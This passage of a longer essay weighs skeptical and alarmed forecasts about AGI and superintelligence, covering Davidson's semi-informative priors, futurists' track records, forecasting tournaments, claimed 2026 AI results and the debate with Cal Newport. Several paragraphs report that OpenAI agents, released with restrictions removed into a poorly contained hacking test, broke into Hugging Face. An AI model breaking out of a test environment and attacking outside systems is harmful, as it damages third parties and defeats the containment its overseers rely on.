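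One argument for skepticism is that only one century can be the most important in history. People have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a century picked at random is the most important is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Karnofsky estimated a 15% to 30% chance that this century is the most important, because AI may lead to a civilization that spreads through the galaxy and lasts for billions of years.

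He answers that this is clearly not a random century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and growth can't continue at the present rate for more than about 80 more centuries. Someone who gives humanity a 10% chance of founding a galactic civilization within the next 100 centuries should give each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it happens. By his own account, other evidence would then have to raise that estimate roughly a hundredfold. A skeptic who doubts that people will ever settle the galaxy would start with a lower estimate. This prior counts against the strongest version of his claim, but AGI could still arrive in a century that isn't the most important one.

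Another reason for doubt is that the economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, whereas AI of the kind Karnofsky describes might double it every year. If such a change were close, growth should arguably have started speeding up already, and in rich countries it had not. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, especially against forecasts of 2036 or earlier, but he replies that growth looks steady only over the last two centuries. Over thousands of years it has accelerated, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an Open Philanthropy report, found that extrapolating this acceleration leads to explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

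He is right to warn against relying on that projection. Heinz von Foerster's population curve was a similar extrapolation, and it failed because growth slowed as people had fewer children. Karnofsky mentions that falling birth rates could similarly hold back the economy. Scholars also disagree about whether growth accelerated throughout history or just jumped a few times. The economic record therefore seems too ambiguous to justify a very low prior, but it gives little support to a high one.

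Skeptics also point to past hype, arguing that enthusiasts have always said thinking machines were close, so there is little reason to believe the latest ones. Another Open Philanthropy report, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts described it as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercial expert systems. If so, AI researchers made one big mistake about human-level AI and then became cautious, partly because of it. The finding covers experts rather than futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who kept making predictions. Karnofsky discloses that the reports behind three of his starting points came from his own foundation, so a skeptic might want someone else to check the history.

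His general complaint is that such rules are too sweeping. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and it is dangerous to reason in a way that would always lead them to deny it. This is a good reason to let evidence override the rules, but a rule that is right 999 times in 1,000 is still an excellent starting point.

### Sixty-four years of trying

The remaining starting point is how long people have been trying. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, asks readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956, when researchers founded the field of AI at a Dartmouth College workshop. Once a year they hear how much work has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asks how likely they should think AGI is by 2036. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually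 any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

He starts with a method that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of days on which it has risen so far. Davidson treats each year of AI research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that someone in 1956 gives the first year a chance of 1/f. Each failure makes success look a little harder, and after n failed years the chance for the next one is 1/(f + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for m more years gives a product in which most terms cancel, leaving

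chance of success within m more years = 1 − (f + n − 1) ÷ (f + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, and 2036 was 16 years away. The table shows the result for several values of f, along with the chance of success within a century that each value would have implied in 1956.

| First-year chance (1/f) | Success within 100 years, as seen in 1956 | Success by 2036, after 64 failures |
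|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 20% |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |

Laplace's own rule sets f at 2, which is absurd here because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast, so Davidson uses common sense and historical comparisons to choose f, which is why he calls the result "semi-informative".

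Most of the dispute is about f, because it determines how much the 64 years of failure matter. If f is 2, those failures cut the chance of AGI in the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66, but if f is 1,000, they cut it only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,064. A skeptic who arrived at 1.5% therefore learned almost nothing from the failures, and must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. Davidson concludes that the common argument "we've been trying for decades and it hasn't worked" can't by itself justify a figure much below 5%. The argument works better against people who were very optimistic at the start.

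Failure to build AGI can also be evidence that it is impossible. Suppose that someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. If they also thought that AGI, if possible, had a 1 in 300 chance of being built in the first year, they should have raised the 20% only to 23% by 2020. If they had started at 1 in 10, they should have raised it to 67%. So enthusiasts who had expected AGI within a decade or so had more reason to conclude that it would never come than people who had expected it to take much longer.

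Davidson chose f by comparing AGI with four groups of things:

- He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that serious scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He considers this the most relevant comparison, and after allowing for the fact that his list contains only successes, it suggested a first-year chance of about 1 in 300.
- Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform the world. If each had a 1% chance a year, about one would arrive every decade, and he expects fewer than half as many. AGI's chance should therefore be below 1 in 100.
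- Only about two technological changes in history have transformed work and society on a comparable scale, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130.
- Mathematicians had solved famous conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. He had the best data for this group but thought it the least relevant.

He settled on a central estimate of 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and says all four arguments are fairly weak. The method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but it can't show who is right, since a skeptic could choose different comparisons.

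With f at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%, but Davidson's final figure was 8% because he also counted effort in other ways. The number of AI papers was rising by about 11% a year, much faster than in most fields, so a calendar year in the 2020s contains far more research than one in the 1960s. When he counted each 1% increase in the total amount of research as an attempt, his central estimate rose to 8%. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. That raised the estimate to 15%, because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so many more attempts would fit into the years before 2036.

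Davidson then combined the three methods, giving each an initial weight of 30% and leaving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He reduced the weight of any method that had given AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020. The combined probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The 2036 figure fell to 1% under less generous assumptions and rose to 18% under more generous ones.

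Several of the other choices matter less than they might seem. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, explains a setting that controls how fast the estimate falls with each failure. In Davidson's usual version, 100 failures lower a 1% estimate to 0.5%, but a person very sure of the 1% might lower it only to about 0.9%. Changing this setting within the range Davidson considers reasonable barely alters the result when f is 300.

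The starting date also matters little. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people were already trying to automate their work then. Counting every year since then equally would put the chance by 2036 at about 0.2%. But Bronze Age years brought very little technological progress, and when Davidson weighted each year by its progress, the whole period before 1956 counted for only about 140 modern years. That lowered the chance from 4.2% to 3.1%.

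A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* raises a more basic objection. The commenter sees no clear sense in which AI research had a "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. Davidson agrees that treating research as a series of equal attempts is unrealistic. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after about fifty years the two models agreed to within a factor of two. That answers part of the objection, but there is still no way to measure f.

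The method should apply to other technologies. An Effective Altruism Forum comment on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests applying it to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. This requires choosing a date when serious attempts began, which could be anywhere from the 1920s, when surgeons grafted monkey glands, to the 2000s. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, though, an extra eighty years of failure would lower the chance in any one year by only about a fifth.

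The method's biggest limitation is that it deliberately ignores what AI can already do. Someone who has been in isolation since 1956 doesn't know whether machines can hold a conversation or write software, and most current forecasts of AGI depend on evidence of that kind. Including this evidence could raise or lower the estimate. Davidson points out that the best systems in 2021 were so far from AGI that it was very unlikely within a few years. Assuming that nobody would build it by 2025 lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Nobody did build it by 2025, but AI systems could do far more by then than in 2021, and his method ignores that progress.

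Moving from Davidson's 13% probability of AGI by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% takes evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Moving from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes a factor of eight. Karnofsky says his probabilities are not much higher than Davidson's, which is fair for 2036. The gap is considerable for the later dates, although part of it may exist because transformative AI could come before AGI. Still, a factor of seven or eight is an ordinary amount of evidence to ask for. A skeptic who starts at one in a million is asking for far more and should explain why.

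### The record of futurists

A reader could also check how often futurists' earlier predictions came true. One blogger did this for the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list whose predictions were old enough to check. The blogger found that 7% of Kurzweil's predictions had come true, compared with 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Buckminster Fuller had made too few clear predictions to score properly, but none of those the blogger found was right. Most of Alvin Toffler's predictions were too vague to check.

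The blogger thought that the worst forecasters rarely examined their past mistakes and applied a favorite big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew little about. Kurzweil, for instance, fitted an upward-bending curve to the progress of computer chips when engineers widely expected the gains in speed from smaller transistors to run out. People with deep knowledge of a field did better. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims, got all of them right.

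These percentages are much less reliable than they look. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credits Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by a year or two. The blogger scored the list Diamandis cited and got 7%. Such a large gap must come mainly from how strictly each of them judged, and nobody seems to have asked a neutral panel to do the scoring. The blogger also chose the successful forecasters from memory, so the comparison between good and bad methods is less reliable than the figures for the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

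Scores also depend on how safe the predictions are. Someone who predicts only near-certainties can score 100%, and Caplan's perfect record partly reflects his caution. The figures aren't probabilities for any particular technology either, so their similarity to Davidson's 8% is a coincidence. They do suggest that a famous futurist's predicted date is, on its own, weak evidence that something will happen by then.

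### How much proof to ask for before preparing

People often prepare for things they don't expect to happen. Most homeowners insure their houses against fire although the chance of a serious fire in any year is well below 1%. What they need to know is whether the chance is high enough to justify the cost. Preparing makes sense when

chance of the event > cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent

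Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a program that would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2036. The program would be worth funding if the chance of AGI by then were above 2%. Davidson's central estimate of 8% is well above that threshold, but his low estimate of 1% is below it. A minister who thought AGI would almost certainly not arrive by then could still sensibly approve the money, yet refuse to spend $10 billion for the same benefit, because that would require a chance above 20%.

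Skeptics and proponents can therefore agree about what to do even if they disagree about whether AGI is coming. Karnofsky relies on this when he says that, given the stakes, people shouldn't wait for expert consensus. But the formula has the same weakness as Rebecca Roache's reply to Alfred Nordmann, since a large enough loss would justify almost any expense. One safeguard is to ask for some evidence that the program would reduce the loss, which is often harder to show than the size of the danger. Another is to compare the program with other uses of the same money, since pandemics and nuclear war also threaten very large losses.

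Preparation can also do harm. Fisher and Severini's worry about competition applies here, because a government that takes AGI seriously may decide that the safest course is to build it before its rivals do. Banning a technology or racing to build it is expensive and hard to undo, so it should require much stronger evidence than monitoring AI systems or paying for safety research, which are fairly cheap and easy to stop.

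The time left to respond after proof arrives also matters. If researchers announced tomorrow that they could stop aging, the number of very old people would grow by only one year's worth of people each year. Governments would have decades to change pensions and retirement ages, so they lose little by waiting for a successful trial. An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, might leave only months between convincing proof and the consequences. Someone who gave both prospects the same 5% chance could reasonably start preparing for superintelligence now and wait for proof before changing the pension system.

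## Predictions about superintelligence

Nobody can check most claims about superintelligence until someone builds it. But people on both sides of the debate have predicted what machines would or wouldn't do by a certain date, and many of those dates have passed.

### Simon and Dreyfus

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work people can do. He had made narrower forecasts in a 1957 speech, which he published with Allen Newell the next year. They expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music of real aesthetic value.

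IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though few mathematicians would have listed it among their field's important questions. By 2026 AI had certainly proved important theorems, almost sixty years after Simon's date. His forecast for 1985 hasn't come true, because there is still a lot of physical work that machines can't do.

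The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), which he wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He argued that early programs had succeeded on simple problems that could be solved by following explicit rules and searching through possibilities, but that people handle harder problems differently. A good chess player notices the interesting part of the board without checking every move, and a listener uses the situation to understand an ambiguous sentence. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write such skills down as rules. He compared researchers who took their early results for progress toward intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he is getting closer to the moon.

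Dreyfus was largely right to criticize programs built on explicit rules. They kept failing outside narrow problems, as Lighthill also complained in 1973, and the systems that eventually worked learned from enormous numbers of examples instead of following rules people had written out. But Dreyfus also argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on having a body and human needs. Today's language models have neither, yet they translate and hold conversations on ordinary digital computers.

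Dreyfus also lost a game of chess in 1967 to MacHack, a program from MIT. His opponents enjoyed this, though he had written only that the programs of 1965 played badly. Dreyfus was the better guide in 1965 to whether thinking machines would arrive by 1985. Simon's dates were much too early, but he has turned out to be closer to the truth about what computers can do.

### Three dismissals from the 2010s

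AI improved quickly after 2012, and several well-known people in technology told the public not to worry about superintelligence. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared such worries to fretting about overpopulation on Mars.

Russell replied in his 2019 article that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take, as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

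The asteroid analogy makes the decision look easier than it was. Astronomers would know when the asteroid would arrive, but AI researchers in 2015 couldn't tell whether they had ten years or two hundred. They also risked wasting effort on machines quite unlike the ones companies eventually built. The second reply is stronger. Ng gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong, but his comparison is less convincing now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Those agents were not superintelligent, but controlling AI had clearly become a practical problem.

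Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell answered that a machine could be better than people in every dimension that matters, though his argument doesn't depend on such a machine. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could say that people are smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

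Some researchers attribute the chimpanzees' advantage to practice, but any ability in which another species beats us would illustrate the point equally well. Kelly's premise has held up, since the AI models of 2026 have very uneven abilities. But it doesn't support his conclusion, because people can ask whether machines are better than humans at the things that bring power, such as science, persuasion and planning, without agreeing on a single scale of intelligence.

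The third dismissal is the AI100 panel's claim that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Anyone who says "never" should be able to answer him, though the panel said only "probably". The prediction about the horizon is easier to judge. With four years left of the period the panel considered, nobody has built a race of superhuman robots, though superhuman software no longer looks remote.

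### How the forecasters did

Forecasters who give probabilities are easier to score. In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what later happened in AI. Three of the questions concerned standard AI tests, namely MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

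| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than actually occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have gotten all four forecasts wrong, so the four misses may amount to little more than one large mistake.

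The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. A general failure to imagine new technology can't explain errors in both directions.

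Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, although many of the questions suited the algorithm because they concerned slow-moving quantities. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to forecasters' views on the risk of human extinction, so the superforecasters' poor record on questions about AI tests is a weak reason to reject their low estimates of that risk. A more relevant question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

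AI researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, and AI did it in September 2026. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on the risks of AI, had himself put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

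He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last. He put many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

Proponents have made the opposite mistake of expecting too much too soon. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions and counted only one, about an olympiad gold medal, as correct. The other four were misses. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and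 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code that year.

Five predictions are too few to compare the two sides, and some of the misses were narrow. Anthropic now says Claude writes more than 80% of the code its engineers add to its products. Todd suggests that anyone who read the company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have made fairly accurate predictions.

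The scenario "AI 2027" did better than most predictions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on quantifiable measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading a scenario they had helped write, and self-grading went badly wrong in Kurzweil's case, but they did report that their scenario had been too fast. It was too slow on revenue, with the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion.

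### What AI can do in late 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude has since cut the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Scott Aaronson, who once found little worth saying about the Singularity, responded to the new proofs with a string of capitalized expletives.

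People contributed to both results. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. So the proofs don't show that AI can replace mathematicians entirely, but they do show that it can produce new ideas at the highest level of at least one field.

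Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can immediately check whether a proof is right. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, instead puts models into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, the leading models scored well over 50%. A model can't look up the rules of a game it has never seen, so these scores are evidence against the common criticism that AI only repeats what it has read.

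The same models still make mistakes that few people would. Even the best models did not reliably answer the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) correctly. Such errors add up over a long job. A job with 30 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, will succeed only about 40% of the time if nobody catches the mistakes. In practice, agents can check their own work, and a mathematician can discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that passes, but a hospital can't use the same trial and error on patients. High scores on hard problems are therefore a poor guide to how soon people will trust AI with easy ones.

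In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith writes that AGI or superintelligence is "certainly here", but that people still drive to work and collect a paycheck as before. Smith is right that daily life has changed little. But today's AI systems still get easy questions wrong, so they don't meet the usual definition of superintelligence. Calling them superintelligent also makes it too easy to conclude that superintelligence changes little.

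A METR report of November 5 on the pace of progress at Anthropic has changed forecasters' views more than any other evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. No figure from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised METR.

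Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. One skeptic of an intelligence explosion complained that the report was "missing too much", and METR's own Ajeya Cotra has called for far more concrete evidence. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The estimate is still better evidence than either side had a year ago, but it covers only tasks with a clear measure of success, which rarely include choosing which research to pursue.

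### Current forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's report, gave the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, which use two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected these milestones soonest, gave the first only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The whole group now expects it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

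Lifland and his colleagues reason that if the pace has doubled and about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. When they then extended several recent trends, most led to a superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's estimate, employees' reports of how much AI helps them, and a chart of how much research AI has automated all depend on information from Anthropic, and an error there could affect several of the results. Lifland's team also published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain mistakes.

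The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports far later dates. Its survey, conducted in April and May, asked panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks and at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

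Those dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Combining the medians gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

| Who, and when in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researcher that can replace the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
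| AI Futures Project, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel experts, April–May | AI better than most professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May | The same | 2047 |
| Sentinel, November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The dates of the two forecasts explain the gap better than their different milestones do. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts decades before the panel expects it to beat the 90th-percentile professional, even though the latter is easier. The panel answered before AI solved Navier–Stokes and before METR's report, and events were already overtaking some of its forecasts. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey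 had closed.

Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Others think the reaction to METR went too far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and asks why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They were right to follow the evidence, but these changes show how much their forecasts depend on the last few months of news.

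If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, many people will conclude that the alarmed forecasters have discredited themselves. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #194* that they should lose some credibility but not all of it. He compares them to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance of winning in 2016 and would have lost some credibility, but not all of it, if Trump had lost.

Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance in 2027, another gives it 2%, and a reader starts out trusting them equally. If the milestone arrives, the reader should be 97% confident in the first forecaster. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall to 29%, and then to 14% if both make the same forecasts for 2028 and the milestone still doesn't arrive. A year without the milestone would therefore be evidence against the AI Futures Project's method, but much weaker evidence than a superhuman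 AI researcher would be against its critics.

### Newport's case against superintelligence

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, posting that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, his colleague Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded the next day and later set out his main points in a blog post.

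In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is, he thinks it will require many key innovations, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. Companies reply that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves. Newport considers this a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. He had also criticized the idea in a *New York Times* article in June, after Anthropic published its report "When A.I. Builds Itself". Observational Epidemiology's *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) praised the article.

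He still thinks AI companies are dangerous. He says the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI, trying to reach a milestone on the way to superintelligence, removed the restrictions on ordinary AI agents and released many of them into a poorly contained test. He expects more harm of that kind and wants governments to intervene. Many people who fear superintelligence would support the same measures.

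In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference explaining how to build fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus*. The audience would demand to know why the speaker thought anyone could clone one. Newport accused the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky of similarly failing to explain why anyone could build superintelligence. He suggested that people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived had begun, after ChatGPT, to ask what would happen *when* it did.

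The best reply came from a commenter, a safety researcher who agrees with Newport that superintelligence won't come from language models or arrive within five years. The commenter asked Newport which of three things he believed. If he thinks superintelligence is impossible, he should explain why brains can do things no machine ever could. If he thinks it is possible but certainly more than twenty years away, he is overconfident, because researchers could invent several new approaches in that time, and even prominent critics of language models think one might succeed. If he thinks it might arrive within twenty years, it deserves discussion now, since people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure.

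The reader then changed the comparison to one in which tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a *Tyrannosaurus*, enthusiasts expected one in five years and skeptics in 15, and some founders of the field thought it might kill everyone. In that case, the reader argued, a talk about fences would be sensible.

This answers the complaint that people shouldn't discuss superintelligence, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near. Another reader objected that experts have a poor record of predicting twenty years ahead, and that people can know the brain is a physical object without knowing how to copy it. Both objections are fair, but they apply equally to anyone who is confident that superintelligence will take longer.

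Newport's claim that superintelligence is "many, many" innovations away has the same problem, because nobody can count the missing steps to something nobody knows how to build. Developers usually find out what a model can do after they have built it, and they didn't know how to prove the Riemann hypothesis when they trained the model that proved it. METR's estimate means that self-improvement is no longer only a trope, although doubling the pace of progress is far from an intelligence explosion. Whether the loop will keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and researchers have only uncertain estimates of that for AI software.

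### Which dismissals have failed

Most of the dismissals that have clearly failed are recent claims about what language models can't do. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, whom Seth Baum had once listed among the skeptics, predicted that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". That December, in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) dismissed language models as predictive text that was "bad at math", five months after AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Newport wrote in his *Tyrannosaurus* essay that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. By 2026, software engineers were giving coding models tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

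Skeptics can avoid embarrassment over such claims by dating them and rechecking them later. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He was probably right at the time. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that they were now close, citing a forecasting contest in which AI held first, fourth and fifth place. He has worked with one of the companies that build such systems, but the contest results are public.

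No existing machine refutes Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AGI is impossible, though they now have to explain why a method that can prove the Riemann hypothesis will fail elsewhere. One of Newport's readers offered a different proof of impossibility, based on Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The reader was ruling out a machine that never makes mistakes or needs help, but a superintelligence only has to be much better than people, who also make mistakes and can't prove everything.

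Newport may still be right that language models alone won't be enough. So far, each time critics have named a limit, developers have found a way past it, sometimes with new training methods and sometimes by letting a model use tools. Whether the result is still "just a language model" increasingly depends on how the term is defined, so his claim will be hard to settle unless he says which abilities he expects these models to keep lacking. Donovan raises a similar problem for proponents when he complains that nobody has agreed on how to measure superintelligence.

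The strongest open objection concerns how much a superintelligence could do. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and will do worse where results come slowly, as in curing cancer. It uses the example of the Manhattan Project, which spent only 4% of its almost $2 billion on Los Alamos, where some of the greatest physicists of the century worked on the atomic bomb, and about 80% on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

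The example shows that brilliant scientists need factories. But budgets are a poor measure of importance, and the factories would have been useless without the physics. A superintelligence might also design cheaper factories or persuade people to build what it wanted. The 2026 proofs don't settle the question, because proving a theorem doesn't require a factory.

On September 13, 2026, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (Bryson, 2026) that AI would not "launch" in the next six months, and that elections, inequality and the environment deserved attention instead. That period ends in mid-March 2027. One version of the AI Futures Project's model, fitted to METR's estimate, has a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, though its authors' own forecasts are later. Even after both dates pass, it may be hard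 to tell which prediction was more accurate, because Bryson doesn't define "launch" and argues that superintelligence has been underway since people learned to write.

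## Predictions about robots

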